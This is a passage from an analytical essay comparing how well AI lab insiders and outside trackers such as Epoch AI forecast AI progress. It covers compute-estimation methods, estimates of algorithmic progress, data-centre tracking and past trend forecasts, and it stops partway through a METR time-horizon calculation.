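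#### What happened in a recession

Managers' earnings forecasts became about 6.5% more accurate relative to analysts' during the recession of December 2007 to June 2009. *Economic Downturns and the Informativeness of Management Earnings Forecasts*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by David Maslar, Matthew Serfling and Sarah Shaikh, reports this result from their analysis of more than 60,000 forecasts that managers issued between 2002 and 2017. It conflicts with the results so far, which suggest that outsiders should gain in a recession because it is news about the whole economy.

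Their explanation is that a downturn makes public information and past experience less useful, while managers still get prompt reports from their own operations and decide how the company will respond. Investors and analysts seem to have recognised this. In downturns, share prices reacted over 28% more strongly than in normal times to the same amount of news in a manager's forecast, and analysts revised their own forecasts by about 8% more. Most of the extra reaction came from bad news, which investors may find more credible because managers have less reason to invent it.

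This doesn't contradict Hutton and colleagues. A 6.5% increase in relative accuracy can still leave analysts ahead for companies whose earnings closely follow the economy, and a recession can affect two similar companies very differently. The period included only one recession, which was unusually severe, so the effect may be smaller in other downturns.

The recession result matters for AI because a recession is something like a trend break. While growth is steady, an outsider can forecast well by extending a long data series. When the pace changes, the series is misleading for a while, and people who see internal results learn of the change sooner, as OpenAI's staff could with reasoning models. But a manager in a recession is still forecasting only one company, so the earnings data don't show whether insiders are also quicker to see how far a change will spread to their competitors, which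 they would need to know to forecast the whole field.

Other differences limit the comparison between company earnings and AI progress. Companies report earnings on a fixed schedule under common accounting rules, so insiders and outsiders both get regular feedback and can learn from their mistakes. AI has only a few frontier labs, and the tests used to measure progress keep changing. Managers can also cut spending or choose favourable accounting methods to reach a figure they have announced, which makes them look like better forecasters than they are. A lab can delay a release until its model is good enough, but it has less power to make a prediction about capability come true.

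### Technology costs

The comparisons in intelligence and earnings set one group's judgment against another's. Outside trackers of AI rely more on measured trends, an approach that has been tested in energy research. *Comparing Expert Elicitation and Model-Based Probabilistic Technology Cost Forecasts for the Energy Transition* (Meng, Way and colleagues, 2021) tests experts' forecasts against those of simple formulas. It uses six technologies for which earlier researchers had asked experts to predict future costs and the actual 2019 costs were known.

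The formulas followed either Moore's law or Wright's law. Under Moore's law, costs fall by a steady percentage each year, as in Farmer and Lafond's model. Under Wright's law, they fall by a steady percentage each time total production to date doubles. If costs fall 20% per doubling, three doublings reduce them to 0.8³, or about 51%, of their starting level. How soon that happens depends on how fast production grows. Similarly, AI forecasters can extrapolate a capability score by date or by training compute.

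Meng and colleagues applied the formulas from various past dates and compared the results with the costs observed in 2019. Overall, the formulas' central forecasts were closer to the actual costs than the experts' were. The experts were also too confident, and their stated ranges contained the actual costs much less often than the formulas' ranges did.

This supports the trackers' method more directly than anything from intelligence or earnings, because forecasts from public data were more accurate than the judgment of people who know the technology well. It doesn't show that outsiders beat insiders, since the experts came from universities and public bodies as well as industry, and anyone inside a solar company could have applied the same formulas. The formulas also had an advantage over the experts, who had to commit to their forecasts in advance. Meng and colleagues chose the formulas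 years later, when it was already clear that such trends had held up fairly well.

Both the experts and the formulas underestimated progress in almost every technology, probably because government policy and growing markets changed the whole energy sector. Extending the trend would usually have been more accurate than relying on the experts, but it would still have underestimated how fast costs fell.

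## How outsiders estimate training compute and algorithmic progress

Meng and colleagues could test cost trends because earlier researchers had recorded the costs. Outsiders tracking AI often have to estimate the data first, since frontier labs rarely publish how much compute they use. Sevilla told Filan that filling the gaps takes "a bit of detective work". Epoch AI's database grew out of a list that Sevilla and Pablo Villalobos began before Epoch existed. They went through about a hundred important machine-learning papers and noted each model's size and the resources that went into it.

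### Three ways to estimate training compute

Epoch AI records a model's training compute when the developer reports it. Otherwise, Epoch estimates it using one of the methods in *Estimation*, the guide to its database.

Epoch prefers to count the operations. For each token it reads, a language model does about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many again, which makes six in total. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the run took about

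6 × (4.05×10¹¹) × (1.56×10¹³) ≈ 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP.

Some models, known as mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters on each token, and then only that part counts.

When a lab hides the size of the model or the amount of data, Epoch can start from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips, the peak speed of each chip, the training time and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 V100-days, or the work of 2,500 V100 chips for one day. A V100 can do up to 1.25×10¹⁴ operations a second. With an assumed utilisation of 30%, the total is

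2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25×10¹⁴) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10²¹ FLOP.

Large training runs typically reach 30–50% of peak speed, because chips wait for data from memory and from each other. For runs in that range, a guess that is also in the range is off by at most a factor of 1.7. Errors are larger when Epoch also has to guess the number of chips or the length of training.

The last method estimates compute from benchmark scores. Epoch AI takes models with known compute and, for each benchmark, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute. It then uses the curve to find the compute that matches the unknown model's score. The final estimate is the median over all the benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch left out models whose compute it knew and estimated their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 5. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the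 method gave 4.6×10²⁴ FLOP, while the true figure was 1.0×10²⁴.

Those tests provide little evidence about the method's accuracy for a lab with unusually efficient training methods, because the curve will overestimate how much compute that lab used. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute needed to reach a given capability can differ between developers by a factor of up to 61. Epoch reduces this error by fitting its curves only to models at least as efficient as Meta's Llama 3 family, but it can't check the estimate for a closed model. It doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which get some of their performance from extra computation when they answer.

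### The case of Gemini Ultra

Google did not disclose the compute used to train Gemini Ultra, so Epoch estimated it with both the hardware and the benchmark methods. For the hardware estimate, Epoch had to guess how many TPUs, Google's own chips, Google had used and for how long. For example, 57,000 fourth-generation TPUs with a peak speed of 2.75×10¹⁴ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for 100 days, would do about 5.4×10²⁵ operations (FLOP). Epoch got a similar answer from Gemini Ultra's published benchmark scores. It settled on 5×10²⁵ FLOP, which could be off by the factor of five that Sevilla mentioned to Filan.

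The two methods use different evidence, so their agreement makes the result somewhat more credible. A mistake about the number of TPUs, for example, has no effect on a benchmark score. But two estimates that could each be several times too high or too low will sometimes agree by luck, and Sevilla still called the result a guess.

An error in a compute estimate is easier to judge when converted into time. If compute grows g-fold a year, an estimate that is wrong by a factor of k puts the model ln k / ln g years too early or too late on the trend. A fivefold error equals one year if compute grows fivefold a year and about 14 months if it grows fourfold. The table converts the average error of the benchmark method and the three confidence grades Epoch gives its database entries, each of which is meant as a 90% range.

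| Possible error | At fourfold growth | At fivefold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times (benchmark method, average) | 7 months | 6 months |
| 3 times ("confident") | 10 months | 8 months |
| 5 times (Gemini Ultra) | 14 months | 12 months |
| 10 times ("likely") | 20 months | 17 months |
| 31 times ("speculative") | 30 months | 26 months |

Google's staff, who knew the true figure for Gemini Ultra, could therefore have been up to a year ahead of Epoch on this one model.

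### What the errors do to a trend

A trend can be much more accurate than the individual estimates behind it. Suppose a tracker has 50 models spread evenly over five years, and each compute estimate has an independent error that is within a factor of five 90% of the time. If compute grew fivefold a year, the tracker's fitted growth rate would usually fall between about 4.3 and 5.9, because most of the errors cancel. Epoch AI estimates fivefold annual growth, with a similar range of four to six.

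Errors that all the estimates share don't cancel out. If every estimate is double the true value, the level is wrong but the growth rate is still right. A bias that changes over time does more harm because it also distorts the growth rate. If the estimates are accurate at the start and double the true value five years later, true growth of 5 times a year will look like 5.7 times a year.

The benchmark method could easily produce a bias of this kind. If the compute needed for a given score falls threefold a year, a curve fitted to last year's models will overstate the compute of this year's models by a factor of three. Epoch declined to use the method on Gemini 2.0 Pro for this reason. However, it had used the method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in the data for its study of compute trends in China, so any fault in the curves would affect all 11 estimates. Epoch also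 warns against using these estimates to study how benchmark scores depend on compute, since they are based on an assumed relationship between the two.

Epoch counts an operation on an 8-bit number the same as one on a 16-bit number, although chips do 8-bit operations faster. Sevilla said that labs had been moving to the shorter formats, so a small part of the measured growth in training compute comes from lower-precision arithmetic.

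Other organisations seldom provide an independent check on Epoch's estimates. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also says that the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, but it takes the data for its chart from Epoch. A systematic mistake by Epoch would therefore be repeated in many places, and the repetition would look like agreement.

### Models have no obvious date

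To draw a trend, a tracker needs each model's date as well as its compute. Epoch uses the public release date because it often doesn't know when training began. Filan pointed out that a company could shift the trend by announcing a model a month earlier, and Sevilla agreed. When compute grows fivefold a year, it grows about 14% in a month.

A constant delay between training and release doesn't affect the growth rate, but it means the trend describes the past. Sevilla guessed in 2024 that the models inside companies were two to four times larger than the public ones. If so, the public trend is six to twelve months behind them at fourfold annual growth, or five to ten months behind at fivefold.

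If the delay between training and release changes, the estimated growth rate will also be wrong. Suppose labs take six months longer to release models at the end of a five-year period than at the start. Five years of growth then appears to take five and a half, and a true growth rate of 5x per year looks like 4.3x. An outsider might mistake the longer release delay for slower growth in training.

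Some models have no clear release date. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available because its capabilities had increased so much, and offered it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Anthropic staff had been using an early version for about six weeks before the announcement. A rule that dates models by public release could use the announcement date for such a model or leave it out of the trend.

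### How Epoch fits algorithmic progress

Nobody has trained a model to the same standard every year and recorded how much compute it took. Epoch therefore estimates algorithmic progress from models that developers built for other purposes. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, collected each model's number of parameters N, number of training tokens D and year t, together with its loss L, which measures how badly it predicts text. They then looked for an equation that would predict the loss from the other three. In simplified form, it is a scaling law with time added:

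L = E + A/(N·eᵍᵗ)ᵅ + B/(D·eʰᵗ)ᵝ

E is the loss that would remain however large the model was, and A, B, α and β are fitted constants. The terms with g and h represent algorithmic progress, which makes a newer model behave as though it had more parameters and more data than it has. Training compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a fixed loss falls by a factor of e^(g+h) a year.

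*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) summarises the result. Across 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. This is a 2.7-fold fall each year, the source of Sevilla's "about 3x". The 95% range was 4.5 to 14.3 months, or a yearly fall of 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold. According to Sevilla, the team tried 14 equations and chose one that fitted their understanding of how scale and performance relate, so the figure depends partly on judgment.

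Labs have made such estimates too. Hernandez and Brown, working at OpenAI, found in 2020 that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, which implies a halving time of about 15 months. Epoch later estimated a halving time of nine months for image recognition, with a range of 4 to 25 months that includes the earlier figure. Both teams could have worked from published models.

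### Whether the gains depend on scale

The equation assumes that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one. Sevilla called this assumption "the bane of my existence" and thought it was probably unrealistic. For example, the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, might be much better than older designs in large runs but no better in small ones. When he spoke to Filan, Epoch had not studied the question systematically.

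In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) removed improvements one at a time from small models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements saved less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, starting from an LSTM (a common design before the transformer), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with generous allowances for better data and other changes they hadn't tested, the total was less than 100, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimate implied about 22,000 for 2012–2023.

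They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a better one. Extrapolated to 2023 compute budgets, it was 352-fold. At that scale, a better balance between model size and data contributed another 3.7-fold, and the improvements whose benefit didn't depend on scale contributed 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360, or 2.1-fold each year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the reduction came from the transformer and the better balance between model size and data, which both matter more in larger runs.

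The experiments are good evidence that the assumption is wrong, but the total is much less certain. The largest transformer tested had 29 million parameters, and the result depends heavily on how well LSTMs would have done at sizes nobody trained. The abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives 6,930 instead of 3,360. With either figure, Ho and colleagues' estimate for large models may be only a few times too high over eleven years, but their estimate for small models is far too high.

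Trackers often forecast progress by treating compute and algorithms as separate sources of growth. When compute grows fivefold a year and algorithms improve threefold, the combined gain is equivalent to 15 times as much compute each year. If money or electricity ran short and compute stopped growing, this approach would still predict a threefold annual gain. On Gundlach and colleagues' account, much of that gain would disappear too, because it came from using the same few discoveries at larger scale.

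The labs are better placed to measure how much a new method helps, because they can train a large model with and without it. That costs far more than most outsiders can spend, and the labs don't have to publish the results.

### Why the estimates run from 3 to 60

Published estimates of algorithmic progress vary even more than this dispute suggests. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. A result that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 10²⁵ FLOP in two years at the low end of that range, and less than 3×10²² FLOP at the high end, which is within reach of far more developers.

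The high figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. The post fits a line to the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached a given capability with less compute than any earlier model. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. This includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows a model's initial training on text, whereas Ho and colleagues mostly measured the initial stage.

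The two estimates measure different things. MIRI's covers catch-up progress, where a developer already knows that the result is possible and can often learn from the leader's methods. Developers at the frontier lack these advantages, so their progress should be slower. Using the higher rate to predict the best models would probably exaggerate their progress a great deal. The analysis also omits closed models without compute estimates. In a comment under *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, its author accepted this as a weakness but expected the true rate to be higher still.

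| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Gains with data and model size held fixed |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 times | Progress since LSTMs, at the compute levels of 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | 2.7 times | Predicting text, 2012–2023 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 times | Recent models, across many benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16–60 times | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 |

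The lowest figure is from Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, and the sixfold one appears in *From AGI to ASI* (2026). *Is there "Secret Sauce"* also points to slow progress, finding that improvements shared by all developers raised efficiency only 7.5-fold while frontier compute grew almost 5,000-fold.

One estimate from inside a lab can be compared with these. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, by Steven Byrnes, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who guessed in 2025 that progress was about fourfold a year. Amodei could see unpublished methods that Epoch couldn't, yet his number was close to Epoch's. Byrnes thinks the agreement is misleading because such figures describe different kinds of progress. Amodei's figure was also only a guess, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic's own measurements show. Even Ho, whose estimate is the most widely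 cited, titled a guide to the subject *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Data centres

Outside trackers can observe data centres more easily than models. Epoch uses satellite images and permits to record the location, power capacity and construction schedule of AI data centres, whichever company owns them. These records are useful for forecasting because a site is visible long before anyone trains a model in it.

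Outsiders can roughly estimate the number of chips in a data centre from its power capacity. An Nvidia H100 draws 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server, then by 1.08 (its figure for 2025) to allow for cooling and other losses. Each H100 therefore needs about 1,380 watts, and a gigawatt can run about 730,000 of them. Newer chips do more work per watt, so the estimate has to allow for the type of chip.

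In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated how much compute five labs had at the end of 2025, using disclosures of power, company accounts, analysts' estimates and its own data-centre research (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026). It measured compute in units of one H100's computing power.

| Lab | Estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
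| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Meta's range is the widest, with a top 2.7 times its bottom. Sevilla allows for the Gemini Ultra estimate being off by a factor of five in either direction, a 25-fold range. This is the best evidence for Sevilla's remark about the forest and the trees, although OpenAI can put its own exact figure in the first row of Epoch's table.

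A lab's total compute is a poor guide to how much it used to train any one model. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between research and serving customers, and that most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* explains that GPT-5's final training run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although the total used to develop GPT-5 was probably higher.

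### Checking the labs' published work

Outsiders can also find mistakes in what the labs publish. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI, led by Jared Kaplan, published a scaling law that led developers to make models too large for the amount of data they used. According to later work cited by Gundlach and colleagues, the law was wrong partly because Kaplan's team used small models and didn't count some of their parameters. Google DeepMind corrected the error in 2022 with the Chinchilla law, but the Chinchilla analysis also contained errors.

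In *Chinchilla Scaling: A Replication Attempt* (2024), Epoch's Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reported errors in DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper. They recovered the data points from one of its charts and repeated one of its three analyses. DeepMind's formula did not fit the points well and disagreed with the other two analyses. Its confidence intervals were also far too narrow, since they would have required more than 600,000 training runs and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. Epoch's new fit agreed with the other two analyses and supported the usual rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

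Epoch worked only from a chart of data that DeepMind had in full, so its better result must have come from more careful analysis. That fits Filan's explanation (that accuracy comes mostly from trying to be accurate) better than Sevilla's about the wider view. The correction changed little in practice because the rule still held. Epoch could make the correction only because DeepMind had published the chart.

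### The missing models of 2026

Compute estimates for new closed models have become scarce. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 AI systems using public records up to August 2026, with compute figures mainly from Epoch. All 35 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had a compute estimate, but 19 of the 27 closed models had none, including every closed model from 2026. Costa chose the systems himself and says the list isn't complete, so the exact share of closed models without estimates means little. Only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon, which leaves very little data for relating compute to what the best models can do.

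Grok 4, released in July 2025, was still the largest known training run on Epoch's list in September 2026. If the compute used in the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year, a run of more than 3×10²⁷ FLOP should have appeared by then. Either growth slowed or the labs stopped disclosing enough for Epoch to identify larger runs, and we can't tell which from the public record.

Outsiders sometimes have very little information to work from. To estimate the training compute of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025, Epoch relied on comments from Anthropic. In one of them, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a business professor, that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars and used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Mollick made this public, and Willison, a programmer, quoted him on his blog. From this, Epoch estimated a range of 1.1×10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP.

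In the LessWrong post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, Vladimir Nesov informally estimates that the largest models of 2026 took about 1.3×10²⁷ FLOP for initial training, and he thinks Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 is probably one of them. He assumes 200,000 H100s or equivalent chips, each with a peak speed of 2×10¹⁵ operations a second, running at 40% utilisation for three months. This is Epoch's hardware method, but every input is a guess. Epoch normally grades such estimates "speculative", which would allow for an error of up to a factor of 31 in either direction. Mythos 5 could then have taken anywhere from 4×10²⁵ FLOP, about as much as Llama 3.1 in 2024, to 4×10²⁸ FLOP, 80 times as much as Grok 4.

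## Trend forecasts checked against what happened

Labs now disclose too little for outsiders to check recent forecasts of training compute. Older forecasts are easier to check, and so are some forecasts about text data, time horizons and benchmark scores.

### OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling

The best-known early trend came from a lab, OpenAI. Its *AI and compute* (2018) estimated the compute used to train 15 well-known AI systems, from AlexNet in 2012 to DeepMind's game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. It found that the compute in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown more than tenfold a year. OpenAI worked mostly from published papers, confirmed most of its figures with the papers' authors, and aimed to be right within a factor of two or three.

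OpenAI wrote that cost would eventually limit the trend and that no one could tell from past growth how long the trend would last. But it also thought growth might continue for several more years, and that it would be a mistake to be confident of a slowdown in the short term.

Growth in training compute slowed almost immediately. In *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, Lyzhov (2021) found that compute had doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, compared with about ten times in the three years before. To stay on OpenAI's trend line, some company would have needed a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's. Lyzhov estimated that such a run would cost $0.2–1.5 billion, while GPT-3 may have cost $5–12 million.

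*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 systems, several times as many as OpenAI had, and found that training compute had doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In *Comparison to OpenAI's AI and Compute*, the same team fitted a trend to roughly OpenAI's period and got a doubling time of 3.7 months, close to OpenAI's figure. So OpenAI had measured its period correctly, but extending the trend would have been a mistake.

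Two DeepMind systems, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, made that mistake easier because they fell near the end of OpenAI's data and made the trend look steeper. A reader of the comparison pointed out that AlphaGo Master used 22 times as much compute as any earlier system in the data. AlphaGo Zero doubled that and remained the largest for almost four years. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* found that frontier compute grew 4.2-fold a year after 2018 with the two systems excluded, and 3.3-fold with them included. The second rate is lower because including them raises the base from which later growth is measured.

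#### Which correction was right

Sevilla's team thought their data could be read as either one trend that had slowed a little or a separate trend for the largest models, starting in late 2015 and doubling only every 9.9 months. They preferred the second reading but warned that the slower growth might be noise.

To test the published trends against later models, the table extends each one from GPT-3 to the release dates of GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. GPT-3 (May 2020) took about 3×10²³ FLOP to train.

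| Trend | GPT-4, March 2023 | Gemini Ultra, December 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: doubling every 3.4 months | 2.8×10²⁶ | 1.7×10²⁷ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, all models since 2012: 5.7 months | 1.8×10²⁵ | 5.1×10²⁵ |
| Sevilla and colleagues, largest models only: 9.9 months | 3.1×10²⁴ | 5.8×10²⁴ |
| Lyzhov, 2018–2020: 24 months | 7.9×10²³ | 1.0×10²⁴ |
| Epoch AI's estimate of the actual figure | 2×10²⁵ | 5×10²⁵ |

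OpenAI's trend gives a figure for Gemini Ultra more than 30 times too high. Lyzhov was right that this trend had ended, but extrapolating the lull he described gives a figure about 50 times too low. The trend for the largest models, which Sevilla's team preferred and which seems the obvious choice for a frontier model, is almost nine times too low, more than the possible fivefold error in the Gemini Ultra estimate can explain. The single trend for all models is almost exactly right.

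The outside forecasters therefore published a correct forecast but preferred an incorrect one. A similar choice affects Epoch AI's own check from 2024. Epoch extended GPT-3's compute at four- and fivefold annual growth and came close to the compute of both later models. However, it had estimated those rates from data that included the two models. Using only data from before GPT-3, it would have chosen a rate between 3.2- and 6.9-fold a year, which gives about 2×10²⁵ to 3×10²⁶ FLOP for Gemini Ultra.

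#### The cost of staying on trend

Rising cost is the most likely reason that the 3.4-month doubling couldn't last. Sevilla told Filan that chips deliver about 35% more computation per dollar each year. If compute grows 11.5-fold a year, as OpenAI's doubling time implies, spending still has to grow about 8.5-fold a year. OpenAI believed that the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 cost single-digit millions of dollars to buy. With spending growing 8.5-fold a year, $5 million would have become about $3 billion in three years.

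Companies spent much less than that. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimate in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 95% range of 2.0 to 3.1. Epoch AI has a related explanation for the slowdown, but not much confidence in it. Until about 2018, experiments were small compared with the computers already available, so researchers could scale up quickly. Runs beyond about 10²² FLOP needed large dedicated clusters, which took longer to build.

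Sevilla's team had nearly four more years of data than OpenAI, so their better figure doesn't show that outsiders forecast better. Carey (2018) is the more impressive outsider. Less than two months after OpenAI published its analysis, he warned in a guest post for AI Impacts that experiments growing at this rate would "quickly become unaffordable". OpenAI had mentioned the same limit but thought it was further off.

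Epoch AI has since forecast another slowdown for a similar reason. *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that investors facing bills of hundreds of billions of dollars will build in smaller steps and wait to see returns. Larger projects also take longer to finish. With so few compute estimates for 2026, nobody outside the labs can yet tell whether this forecast is coming true.

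### A lucky number from 2021

In August 2021, before he joined OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a story describing each year from 2022 to 2026. In the part about 2024, the largest training run uses about 5×10²⁵ FLOP. Filan told Sevilla it was "kind of freaky" that this matched Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra.

The match is only approximate, because Epoch's estimate could be off by a factor of five. It also depends on how one dates a model. Google announced Gemini Ultra in December 2023. The largest well-documented model from 2024 is Meta's Llama 3.1, at 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which still fits. But Kokotajlo was writing about the most compute used in a training run, and *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum post, estimates that GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, both released in 2025, took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP in 2024. If that estimate is right, Kokotajlo's figure was too low by a factor of six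 for training runs carried out in 2024, and right only for models released by the end of that year.

A single close forecast is also weak evidence of skill. Suppose a forecaster is typically off by a factor of five in either direction. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, about one forecast in five will still land within a factor of 1.5 of the truth. Filan noticed this number because it matched, and he could have checked many others in the story.

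A better test is to grade all the predictions, as *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) did for 35 predictions about 2022–2024. Its yearly counts add up to 19 correct, 9 partly correct or ambiguous, and 7 wrong. The share of fully correct predictions fell from seven of nine for 2022 to seven of sixteen for 2024. This is a good record for such a detailed story, and the grader thought the technical predictions did better than the social ones. But he spent only about an hour on the grading and relied mostly on intuition.

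Even the grades for compute are debatable. Kokotajlo wrote that 2024 would bring no models substantially bigger than those of 2023, and the grader listed this among his most impressive predictions. But in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026), Kokotajlo agreed with Collier that some bigger models had been trained in 2024. He also accepted that he had overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories, and that the flood of AI propaganda he expected had mostly not appeared.

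Kokotajlo told Collier that he extrapolated trends from the work of the forecaster Ajeya Cotra and asked himself what the obvious next step would be at each stage. He thought he "kind of got lucky" with the exact years. His method was therefore partly the same as Epoch's, and it is hard to say how much the story added beyond the extrapolated trends.

### GPT-5 and the move to reinforcement learning

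One of Kokotajlo's successes was predicting that in 2025 developers would no longer favour making models bigger and would instead let them work for longer before answering. Something like this happened at OpenAI, and it broke the trend in the compute used for its main models.

GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. If training compute had kept growing four- to fivefold a year, GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship model of August 2025, would have taken about 6×10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch estimates that it took less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. *Slowdown After 2028* estimates that GPT-4.5 took about 3×10²⁶ FLOP. If that is right, GPT-5 fell short of the trend by at least a factor of two.

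OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning was a cheaper way to improve its models. In this kind of training, a model attempts many problems and developers adjust it to make successful attempts more likely. According to Epoch, OpenAI could gain more, for the time being, by adding reinforcement learning to a smaller model than by doing the initial training on a larger one, and it could release the result sooner.

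Someone who watched the whole field would have been less surprised by GPT-5. xAI released Grok 4 a month earlier, and Epoch AI estimates that its training took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, which matches fourfold annual growth from GPT-4. The largest known training run was therefore still on trend, even though OpenAI had departed from it. This is the clearest case for Sevilla's remark about the forest and the trees, since a forecast based on OpenAI alone would have suggested that compute had stopped growing.

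Epoch also predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, because a developer can scale up reinforcement learning quickly only until it makes up a large share of the total. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but nobody outside the company can confirm the prediction yet. OpenAI probably had enough hardware. *Slowdown After 2028* forecast that the company's data centre in Abilene, Texas, would have 400,000–500,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a training run of about 4×10²⁷ FLOP. But a lab doesn't always use all its available compute on one model, as GPT-5 shows.

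#### Right about money, wrong about methods

A forecaster can also get compute right and misjudge how much developers will achieve with it. A commenter on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander on earlier forecasts by Cotra and Tom Davidson. Both were close on how much companies would be willing to spend and how much computation a dollar would buy. But they assumed algorithms would improve by 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%, which means tripling every year. Over five years, 30% growth compounds to a factor of 3.7 and yearly tripling to a factor of 243, so this one input makes the forecast about 65 times too low.

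Alexander traces Cotra's number mainly to Hernandez and Brown's AlexNet study, but the study can't fully explain it. Hernandez and Brown found a 44-fold gain in seven years, or about 70% a year, so Cotra must have expected slower progress than they found.

### When the text runs out

Forecasts about training data had a different problem, which is that the amount of usable text depends on what developers learn to do with it. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch predicted that language models would probably exhaust the supply of high-quality text, such as books, scientific papers and the better parts of the web, before 2026. They expected low-quality text to last until some time between 2030 and 2050.

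They revised the forecast in 2024, estimating the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens and expecting models to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032. They changed the estimate because of two findings by other researchers. Carefully filtered web pages were at least as good for training as books and papers, which made the stock of good text about five times as large. Developers could also train on the same text several times without much loss, which increased the effective stock by another factor of two to five. Applying both factors to their earlier estimate of roughly 10 trillion tokens gives 100–250 trillion, which accounts for much of the increase.

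In one sense, the first forecast came true. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on 15.6 trillion tokens in 2024, more than Epoch's first estimate of the whole stock of high-quality text. Much of Meta's data was presumably web text that Epoch would not have counted as high-quality in 2022. Villalobos and colleagues were about right on how much text developers would want, but they underestimated how much of the web developers could use.

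The revised forecast can't be graded yet because its range has only just begun. Alibaba reported training Qwen3, a 2025 model, on about 36 trillion tokens, roughly an eighth of the estimated stock. If the largest datasets doubled every year from there, they would reach about 300 trillion tokens in 2028. The leading closed labs don't publish their figures, so the stock could run out without outsiders noticing. *Slowdown After 2028* still lists a "data wall" among its reasons to expect slower growth after that year. Reinforcement learning may make the date when the stock runs out matter less, because a model learns from its own attempts and needs less new human text.

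### METR's time horizon

METR published its first trend in March 2025, reporting that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A forecast based on this trend later missed by more than any other known forecast of AI capability made from a measured trend.

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, and METR puts its time horizon at 60 minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 followed on 5 February 2026, 346 days later. With a doubling time of 207 days, the forecast for that date is

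60 × 2^(346/207) ≈ 191 minutes,

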